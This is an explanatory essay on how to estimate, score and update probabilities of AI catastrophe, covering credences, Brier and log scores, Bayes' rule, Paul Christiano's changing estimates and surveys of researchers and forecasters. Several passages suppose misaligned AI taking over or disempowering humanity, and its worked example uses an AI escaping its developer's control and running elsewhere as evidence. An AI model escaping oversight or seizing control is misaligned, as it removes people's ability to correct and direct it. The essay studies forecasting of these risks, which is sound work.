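# Probabilities of AI Catastrophe: How to Estimate Them, Test Them Against Critics, and Find What Would Change Them

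## What does it mean to put a probability on catastrophe from AI?

A probability of AI catastrophe is a person's estimate, usually given as a percentage, of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to kill a large part of humanity, wipe it out, or permanently deprive humans of control over their future. Its informal name is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". People who give high estimates mostly have in mind future systems far more capable than humans, which might pursue goals their makers never intended or which someone might use to build weapons. People who give low estimates tend to expect that such systems will take a long time to arrive, that society will respond to the danger, or that killing everyone would remain very hard even for a capable AI.

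The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, called the term "suddenly mainstream". Public estimates vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and around 20% from Elon Musk, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, said only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has given 10% to 20% but also describes all such figures as wild guesses. Some of this variation is real disagreement, and some arises because the speakers are answering different questions. Most public estimates come without a definition or a date, so a listener cannot easily tell the two apart.

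### A degree of belief about a single event

A surgeon who quotes a 2% risk of infection is usually reporting a frequency, meaning that about two of every hundred patients who had the operation got an infection. Nobody can produce such a count for AI catastrophe, because it has never happened and, in its worst form, could happen only once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) describes a problem for the view that probabilities are simply frequencies. A coin tossed exactly once comes up heads in all of its tosses or in none, so its probability of heads would have to be 1 or 0, whatever its bias. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it also applies to elections and wars. Richard von Mises, a leading frequentist, accepted that the probability that one particular person will die "has no meaning at all for us". Anyone who agrees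 with him should reject every p(doom), whether high or low.

Borrowing a frequency from similar cases does not get around this, because someone has to choose the cases. A man's estimated chance of living to 80 depends on whether he is grouped with men, non-smokers or philosophy professors. With AI, the choice can decide the answer. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk. According to *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Jhrosenberg, AvitalM and colleagues, 2024), the sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

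A person's p(doom) is a credence, which is a degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The classic way to define a credence uses bets. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone with a credence of 5% regards 5 cents as the fair price and would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at that price. This definition has an obvious weakness when the event is the end of the world, because the winner could not collect. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, a man in Britain placed such a bet, which would have paid him a million pounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one repair, which is to look only at the price a person considers fair, whether or not they ever bet.

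Two well-informed people can hold different credences, but each person's credences must be coherent, meaning consistent with one another. Suppose someone gives 5% to a sudden AI disaster that kills everyone but only 3% to one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. These credences are incoherent, because any disaster of the first kind is also one of the second. A bettor could sell this person a ticket that pays $1 on extinction for 5 cents, and buy from them a ticket that pays $1 on mass death for 3 cents. The bettor would keep at least 2 cents whatever happens, because whenever the extinction ticket pays out, the mass-death ticket does too. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. A person can avoid one with a p(doom) of 99.99% or of one in a million, so coherence alone cannot show that a number reflects the real world.

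### Which catastrophe, by when, and on what condition

In an online discussion, *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, one commenter's main complaint is that "doom" may mean AI takeover, human extinction, extinction through takeover, or the loss of all value. *Quick polls on AGI doom* reports a poll on a forum for people interested in such risks (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever human workers can). About 80% of the 21 respondents did not count the disempowerment of humanity as "doom". The sample is tiny, but it shows that people who use the word do not all mean the same thing by it.

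Researchers who want an answer that can be checked later define catastrophe by a threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (described by Hadshar and the institute) and again in an expert survey of May and June 2026, reported in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a much wider notion of catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020).

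| Outcome | What counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Major harm event | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Global catastrophe | Over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years | Forecasting Research Institute; nearly the same in Hadshar |
| Extinction | Humanity dies out or falls below 5,000 people | Hadshar |
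| Existential catastrophe (narrow) | Extinction; or, for at least a million years beginning before 2100, a world economy under $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars or a population under 1 million | Jhrosenberg and colleagues |
| Existential catastrophe (broad) | Extinction, a collapse of civilisation without recovery, or a permanent dystopia | Ord |
| Displacement | AI is the main force that determines the future, with at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023 | Jhrosenberg and colleagues |

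The definitions in these rows classify some important outcomes differently. If AI systems permanently seized control while the economy boomed and several hundred million people lived on without any say in what happens, that would be displacement. It may well count as an existential catastrophe on the broad definition, but it does not on the narrow one. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised this distinction in reply to Jhrosenberg and colleagues. He thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, though his views otherwise resembled those of the concerned group. He also asked whether "displacement" would cover people who freely defer to AI advisers that serve them well, and the institute notes that not every participant would see displacement as bad.

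*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord deliberately leaves his thresholds vague, requiring only that the greater part of humanity's potential be gone. His definition includes bad futures that a more precise population count misses, but two people who bet on it could disagree for years about who had won.

The end date changes the probability as much as the definition of catastrophe does. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster (a generalist with a proven record in forecasting contests) gave extinction caused by AI a 0.0001% chance by 2030 and a 0.38% chance by 2100, which is 3,800 times as high. A forecast about whether it will "ever" happen has no end date, so no one can mark it as wrong.

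Then there are conditions. A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that something else happens, and it combines with the chance of that assumption as follows:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if powerful AI) + P(no powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if none)

Suppose two people both think that powerful AI, if built this century, carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that the risk without it is negligible. If one thinks there is a 90% chance that it will be built and the other 20%, their overall estimates are 9% and 2%, even though they agree about how dangerous the technology is. Estimates can also depend on how fast AI progresses. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the probability of global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, so quoting the 10% without its condition misreports the estimate.

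Forecasters can also disagree about which catastrophes count as "from AI". If terrorists use a chatbot's help to make a virus, some forecasters will blame the AI and others the terrorists. Those in the 2026 survey who attributed most catastrophic risk to AI argued that AI is becoming involved in every path to disaster. Others treated risks other than AI as substantial in their own right.

### Calibration and discrimination

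Suppose it rains on 10 days out of 100. Forecaster A says "10%" every morning. A is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often it rains. But A doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, because A lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Forecaster B says 40% on 20 of the days, and it rains on 8 of them. B says 2.5% on the other 80, and it rains on 2 of them. B is as well calibrated as A and also discriminates between wet and dry days.

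Calibration alone is a poor guide to the quality of forecasts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* cite a point by the philosopher James Joyce, which a third forecaster, C, can illustrate. C says 60% before every wet day and 5% before every dry one. C is badly calibrated, since it rained every time C said 60%, yet anyone would rather have C's forecasts than A's. For AI, however, poor calibration is the more important failing. A person could rank the dangers to humanity correctly and still give each one a probability a hundred times too high.

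### Why honesty pays under a proper scoring rule

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a mark. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) credits the two most common rules to Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952. The Brier score is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Low marks are good. Over the hundred days A averages 0.09, B 0.0675 and C about 0.018. (Some authors double the formula, so that the worst mark is 2 instead of 1.) The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, in units called nats. Someone who said 10% scores −ln 0.10 ≈ 2.30 if the event occurs and −ln 0.90 ≈ 0.11 if it does not.

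Both rules are strictly proper: forecasters expect their best mark by stating their true credence, and any other statement makes the expected mark worse. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) calls the enforcement of honest and careful forecasts the main benefit of such rules. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. If the true chance is q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

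The last term does not depend on the forecaster's answer, and the squared term is zero only when p = q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Not every sensible-looking rule has this property. If the penalty were the distance between p and o, a forecaster who believes 10% would expect a penalty of 0.18 for saying 10% and 0.10 for saying zero, and so would do best to say zero.

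Here are the expected penalties when the true chance is 1%:

| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0100 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 3% | 0.0103 | 0.065 |
| 10% | 0.0180 | 0.127 |

When the true chance is 1%, saying 10% instead worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0081 and the expected log score by about 0.07 nats. The top row shows where the two rules differ. Under the Brier score, "impossible" does almost as well as the truth and better than 3%. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the general result that, under the Brier score, a forecast of zero beats any forecast above twice the true chance. This is because the Brier score depends on absolute differences between probabilities, while the log score depends on ratios. If the true chance is 10% and the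 forecaster says 1%, the Brier penalty is again 0.0081, but the log penalty doubles to about 0.14 nats.

For this reason Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, favour logarithmic rules for threats to humanity's survival. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens can recover under the Brier score but not under the log score. Some scholars would also penalise underestimates of such threats more heavily than overestimates, since missing a real threat is so much worse. Karger and colleagues object that this would distort the forecasts. Policymakers can weigh the two kinds of error differently themselves, but only if the forecaster hasn't already adjusted the estimate. This objection seems right whatever one thinks of the size of the risk.

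### Why the record stays thin

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, over many cases. But on a single question about a rare event, a forecast of zero usually scores best because the event usually doesn't happen.

If one forecaster gives each of 31 independent, comparable ventures a 1% chance of disaster and another gives each 10%, the probability that all 31 end safely is 0.99^31, about 73%, under the first forecast and 0.90^31, about 4%, under the second. Seeing all 31 end safely would therefore favour the 1% forecast by (0.99/0.90)^31 ≈ 19 to 1. That is fairly strong evidence, but it takes 31 trials, and a single disaster among them would cut the ratio to less than 2 to 1. Telling 0.1% from 1% with the same confidence would take about 325 ventures, all ending safely.

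Earthquake forecasters also work with tiny probabilities, but they can divide a region into small cells and average the scores across all of them. Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be scored this way. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. A catastrophe might leave no one to score these forecasts, and if none happens by 2100, that outcome will favour the sceptics' estimate by 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1.

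Harford makes the same point about the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who countered vague punditry by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. This method is of little use for forecasts of human extinction. Tetlock now takes part in a project in which AI forecasters give probabilities for AI disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can eventually be scored, but it is unclear how far skill at those carries over to the largest. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says researchers do not yet know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, so the figures may be too high or too low.

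### Whose numbers, and what to do with them

Most of the figures come from four groups. AI researchers build or study the technology, but few have a track record in forecasting. AI-risk specialists have thought longest about the danger, but many entered the field because they were already worried. The concerned participants in the 2023 project came through referrals from its funder's staff and from the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. Superforecasters have a track record, mainly on short-run questions about geopolitics and economics, but Hadshar finds limited evidence that their skill carries over to technical subjects or distant dates. Members of the public, whom the institute surveyed alongside experts in 2026, have no special knowledge.

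None of these groups has a track record of forecasting AI catastrophe, so nobody can settle the dispute by picking the best past forecaster. People who want to make progress can improve their estimates by stating precise claims, keeping records and practising on questions that resolve soon. They can also find critics who know the case for concern well enough to say where it fails, and look for questions that will be answered within a few years and whose answers would change an honest person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe by the end of the century.

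## How can a person form, record and improve such a probability?

### Why words are not enough

Most people describe a danger in words such as "unlikely" or "a real risk", and two people can agree on the words while holding very different credences. In March 1951, US intelligence officials wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was "a serious possibility" that year. A few days later, the State Department's head of policy planning asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase meant. Kent had in mind about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed something much lower. Kent writes in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

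Kent's remedy was a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. He reserved "possible", without any adjective, for events whose odds an analyst could not estimate. Some of his colleagues, whom he called the poets, replied that the chart gave language a bogus precision and that many readers would miss the distinctions. Kent admitted the second point and gave up on an agreed vocabulary. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on the meaning of "probable" but much disagreement about other expressions.

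Even if everyone used the chart, it would work badly in a debate about AI, because its lowest band runs from 2% to 12%. It has no phrase for 0.12%, the sceptics' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project.

### What rounding costs

A critic of numerical probabilities could accept all this and still say that the extra digits carry no information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested that claim on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. In the sample, 1,832 volunteers gave percentages on 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

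Friedman and colleagues sorted the percentages into the categories that analysts use when they write in words, and replaced each one with the midpoint of its category. With three categories (low, moderate and high confidence), for example, forecasts of 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. They then recalculated the Brier scores. If the digits had been noise, rounding would have left the scores unchanged or improved them. On average it made them worse:

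| Vocabulary | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories (likely true or likely false) | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |
| Three levels of confidence | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% worse | 40% worse |
| The seven categories US intelligence recommended in 2015 | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |

The superforecasters' average losses look so large partly because even a small increase is a large percentage of a score near zero. Their median losses were 142%, 55%, 10% and 1.7%. For most people, then, using seven well-chosen phrases loses little accuracy, provided that everyone attaches the same numbers to them, which Kent's experience suggests they won't.

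The forecasts that matter most for AI risk are those below about 15%, and the results for these are mixed. When Friedman and colleagues rounded them all to roughly 7%, the superforecasters' Brier scores got 86% worse on average. For forecasters as a whole, the average score got 3.4% worse, but the median improved slightly. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily, both the average and the median improved. So when someone without a track record says 1% instead of 7%, the difference may not be informative. People should therefore distrust their own very small numbers until they have tested them on something, but they need not raise every small probability to 7%, since that figure suited a set of questions on which unlikely events happened fairly often.

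### What makes forecasters better

The Good Judgment Project also ran experiments on how to improve forecasts. In *Forecasting tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) write that the project beat the simple average of the crowd because it trained forecasters, used teams and prediction markets that rewarded careful thinking, put the best performers in elite teams, and found better ways to combine forecasts.

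The evidence on training is the easiest to interpret, because the project assigned people to it at random. The module took less than an hour and taught forecasters to look up how often similar events had happened, average independent estimates, revise in proportion to new evidence and watch for common biases. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that it improved Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years. The yearly results for training in probabilistic reasoning were 10%, 12%, 6% and 7%, so the published range is right to within a percentage point. Untrained people working alone had an average score of 0.189 in Friedman and colleagues' data, and an 11% improvement would lower that to 0.168.

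In the fourth year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show which lessons they had used. Forecasts that drew on comparison classes (groups of similar past events) were more accurate than those that used none of the lessons, but the political science lessons had no such benefit. Forecasters chose which lessons to apply, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap in accuracy.

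The project also randomly assigned people to work in teams or alone. Trained forecasters in teams averaged 0.136, 28% better than untrained people working alone. These figures leave out everyone who made fewer than 25 forecasts in a year, so they may not measure the effect of training and teamwork exactly.

The evidence for frequent updating is weaker. Forecasters who made more forecasts per question were more accurate, but they were not randomly assigned to update often, and people who care about a question may both follow it closely and think harder about it. Taking part in an earlier year of the tournament did not significantly improve scores by itself. Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes a calibration game that the funder commissioned for its staff and then made public. Someone who wants to practise alone can use it.

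No one knows whether any of this improves a forecast of AI catastrophe. *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the project to argue that people can get better at forecasting unique events. The tournament's questions did concern one-off events, but not rare or distant ones. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions looked between a month and a year ahead, and the organisers chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%. On average, forecasters made their predictions 76 days before the question closed.

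The tournament could hardly have detected an improvement on rare events anyway, because the Brier score barely changes when a forecast of a small probability becomes more accurate. If the true chance is 0.1%, lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% improves the expected score by less than 0.0001, while the average score in the project was about 0.15. The most useful lesson is also hard to apply to AI, because the two sides start from different comparison classes. Training may still help indirectly, since an estimate for 2100 depends partly on what happens in the next year or two, and questions about that period are much like the ones in the tournament.

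### A record that someone can check

A person who has never put a number on AI catastrophe can find a first one by comparison. Is it more or less likely than drawing a red ball from an urn with 5 red balls among 100? If it seems less likely, try 1 in 100, and so on until the two seem equal. The answer will be rough, but writing it down properly makes it possible to improve. Here is an invented example:

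| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years, with AI as the main cause |
| Deadline | The deaths begin before 1 January 2050 |
| Conditions | None; the estimate allows for whatever precautions people take |
| Date of the estimate | 5 December 2026 |
| Own impression | 5%, with a range of 1% to 15% |
| After weighing other people's views | 4% |
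| Reasons | Developers cannot yet reliably control what their systems aim for; but killing so many people would be hard, and governments would probably react to early disasters |
| What would raise it | By the end of 2028, an AI system escapes its developer's control and keeps running elsewhere for a month |
| What would lower it | The end of 2028 passes without such an escape |

A probability already expresses uncertainty, but a range around it can show how far the person expects the number to move if they think longer or learn more. A 5% that might be 15% by next week is a weaker basis for a decision that can wait than a 5% that hasn't changed for years. For a single bet, the range adds nothing. As Friedman and colleagues point out, someone who thinks a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range should bet as if it were the midpoint.

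Keeping the two estimates separate guards against counting the same opinion twice. Suppose Ana's own reasoning leads her to 20% and Ben's leads him to 2%. They respect each other equally, so both adopt the geometric mean of their odds. Ana's odds are 1:4 and Ben's are 1:49, so the mean is 1:14, or about 7%. If both publish only the 7%, a third person sees two experts in close agreement, when their own estimates differ by a factor of ten. People who report their own impression give others new information. For a decision, though, the better number is usually the one that takes other informed people into account (often called an all-things-considered view), since each person may have missed something that others noticed.

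Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, comes close to this standard. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives arguments for earlier and later dates, and defines a "point of no return" after which humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He also says that he mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on timing, and that he leans towards its later dates partly out of respect for outside opinion, so readers can see that his forecast is not independent of the group's.

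### Revising by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule tells a person how far to move when evidence arrives. It is easiest to apply to odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The person in the example begins at 5%, or odds of 1:19. Suppose they think an AI escape by the end of 2028 has a 60% chance if the world is heading for catastrophe by 2050 and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is then 60/20, or 3. If the escape happens, the odds become 3:19, and the new credence is 3/22, or about 14%.

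Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 50 lead to catastrophe and 950 do not. An escape happens in 30 of the 50 and 190 of the 950, so 30 of the 220 futures with an escape end in catastrophe.

If no escape happens, 20 futures with a catastrophe and 760 without remain, so the credence should drop to 2.6%. Someone who would go up to 14% after an escape has to come down when none occurs, and to keep an honest record they should write down both changes in advance. The possible changes also have to balance out, so a person who expects their credence to be higher next year should raise it now. Here, a 22% chance of moving to 13.6% and a 78% chance of moving to 2.6% average out to the original 5%.

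Most news is much weaker evidence than this. A report that is 1.2 times likelier if the danger is real moves 5% to only 5.9%, so someone who follows a question closely should usually make small changes. Counting the same event twice is another mistake. If two newspapers cover the same escape and the reader multiplies the odds by three each time, the probability rises from 5% to 32%.

The likelihood ratio is also a judgement, and people can disagree about it. A sceptic may think that escapes are about as likely in safe futures as in dangerous ones, because early systems will be clumsy and companies careless in both. The sceptic's ratio is then close to 1, and an escape would barely change their probability of catastrophe. If both sides write down their ratios beforehand, they at least can't choose them afterwards to suit the news.

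No evidence can move a credence of exactly zero, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. In November 2026, the technology commentator Prakash Narayanan told Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI risk, that his probability of doom by 2050 was "literally zero" and not even 1 in 100,000. According to Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Narayanan argues that no single AI can take control of the future in a market where somebody has to pay for every data centre. This is a reason for a low estimate, and someone convinced by it could say one in a million. Evidence could change that estimate, though it would still be very confident. Raising it to 5% would take evidence about 53,000 times as likely in a doomed world as in one that avoids doom.

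### One person's estimates over five years

Paul Christiano has estimated AI risk more often, and for more versions of the question, than almost anyone. He helped invent training AI systems on human feedback, heads the Alignment Research Center and has worked on AI safety for the US government. In September 2026 he joined OpenAI's board.

His early figures come from an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) and from a list he published in 2023, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. His more recent statements, all from 2026, are *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), a lecture series published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026).

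| Date | Outcome | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Expected loss of human potential from misaligned AI | None stated | 10% to 20% |
| 2023 | Takeover by AI that humans build | Before human mental work becomes obsolete | 15% |
| 2023 | Takeover by that AI or by smarter AI it later builds | No calendar date | 22% |
| 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
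| 2023 | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within 10 years of such AI | 46% |
| September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Next year | 4% |
| September 2026 | The same | Next three years | 15% |
| November 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | Next year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November 2026 | AI takeover | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way | "something like a coin flip" |

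The 2021 figure is an expected loss, not the probability of an event, so a 15% chance of losing all of humanity's potential and a 30% chance of losing half of it would both count as 15%. In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten (2023) listed well-known people's estimates and gave Christiano's as "10 - 20%", with no outcome or date.

Christiano gave all four figures at once in 2023, and they differ because they answer different questions. Of the 20% for most humans dying, 11 points came from AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as a more destructive war. The 46% included the 22% for takeover, those 9 points and another 15 for other ways of spoiling the future. A journalist could correctly have reported his "p(doom)" that year as 15%, 20%, 22% or 46%. Christiano asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure. He said he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the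 day after, usually without any new evidence, so differences of that size between two of his statements don't necessarily show that he changed his mind.

He gave a figure of 15% in both 2023 and 2026, but his view changed. The 2023 figure covered takeover at any time by AI that humans build, while the September 2026 figure covered loss of control within three years. The two outcomes are similar, though worded differently, so his total for all years must now be higher than 15% unless he thinks the danger will vanish after those three years. Much of the change comes from his expecting very advanced AI sooner. In a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. In November 2026, he told the podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow down.

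His estimate of the risk without precautions seems to have changed much less. In 2023 he put the chance of takeover by AI that humans build at about 50% if nobody made any effort to avoid it, and warned that it was unclear what "no effort" meant. In his November 2026 lecture, he again gave about even odds for the fastest and easiest path. The two conditions aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that he has become more worried mainly because he expects powerful AI sooner.

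It is unclear whether Christiano raised his one-year estimate from 4% between September and November 2026. He said that the risk is more like 10% than 1%, and 4% arguably fits that description, being four times as large as 1% but only two and a half times smaller than 10%. The Next Web's headline on the article by Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, makes a rise to 10% look more certain than his words do. He did say, in a passage of the interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), that two developments over the previous two months were "large updates" about how quickly AI could advance: the performance of AI systems on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and reporting by Anthropic and the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled. If he did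 go from 4% to 10%, the odds rose from 1:24 to 1:9, which corresponds to evidence about 2.7 times likelier if a takeover is coming within the year than if it is not. That is a plausible size for such news, but he gave no second figure that would confirm it.

His caveats stayed much the same throughout. In September he called his numbers a way of stating subjective beliefs and "not a claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates". In the lecture he said there was no set of similar cases that could show whether the chance of a takeover is 10% or 50%. When he calls an estimate "all things considered", he seems to mean that it allows for the precautions people will probably take. That doesn't imply that he has also averaged in the views of people who disagree with him.

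A year without a takeover would favour a forecast of 4% over one of 10% by only about 1.07 to 1. Christiano's forecast of superintelligence is easier to check. He gives it a one in three chance of appearing by November 2027 if developers do not slow down. If they do not slow down and it has not appeared by then, the outcome will favour a forecast of 3% over his by about 1.5 to 1. If it has appeared, the outcome will favour his by about 11 to 1.

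## What probabilities have people given, and how far do they depend on the question?

Estimates from group surveys, like Christiano's four figures from 2023, are often answers to different questions. They also depend on who is asked, who replies (many don't), and how hundreds of answers are combined into one number. Most of the best-known group estimates for extinction, takeover or mass death caused by AI lie between 0.4% and 25%. In one case, though, changing the format of the question lowered the public's answer from 2% to well under one in a million.

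### The main surveys and panels

AI researchers have answered the same questions for longer than any other group. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of its survey of authors at leading AI conferences and journals, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 round, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,321 got the general question of how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. For that round, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the same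 question.

The median can double from 5% to 10% when only a few people in every hundred change their answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, so few choose anything between 5% and 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other once more than half give at least 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, with all the wordings taken together, 51% did. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

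Other projects asked fewer people to do more work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* summarises the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. In the same year, 13 members of Samotsvety, a team with strong records in forecasting contests, estimated the chance that misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) would take over by 2100. Their estimate was 25%, assuming no other catastrophe happens before AI systems that can plan and act strategically are built.

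The Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In the panel's ninth wave, the institute described two scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

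*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 separate risks from AI. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models the AI researchers' general question.

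| Who answered | When | Outcome and deadline | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment; no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Grace and colleagues |
| AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Portfolio |
| 80 superforecasters | June to October 2022 | AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% | Forecasting Research Institute |
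| AI experts in the same tournament | June to October 2022 | The same | Median 3% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 13 Samotsvety forecasters | 2022 | Misaligned AI takes over by 2100, if no other catastrophe comes first | 25% | Samotsvety |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | May to June 2026 | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |
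| 272 experts in a Delphi study | Late 2025 | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm by late 2030, with no new precautions | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks | Saeri and colleagues |
| 241 language models | November 2026 | Same question as the AI researchers | Median 10%, mean 10.2% | Kauk |

No two human groups in the table answered exactly the same question, except the two rounds of AI researchers and the two halves of the tournament.

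### What counts as a catastrophe

The Delphi study set a much lower bar than the others, so its percentages are less alarming than they look for a period of only five years. Its threshold was one million people, whereas a tenth of the world's population is over 800 million. Losses of $100 billion were also enough by themselves, as was intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the global collapse of democracy.

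The probabilities of the 24 risks can't be added together either, because the risks overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the 18 risks that reached 10% were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could push individual risks above or below 10%.

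A low bar cannot be the whole explanation, because experts on the Longitudinal Panel also considered a low bar and gave lower numbers. Their question covered a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031. The Delphi experts gave 21.5% to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, over almost the same period and with a higher threshold for deaths. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can pull up, and they counted gradual and intangible harms as well as single events. They also told the experts to assume that nobody adds new precautions. Any of these differences, or the choice of experts, could account for the gap.

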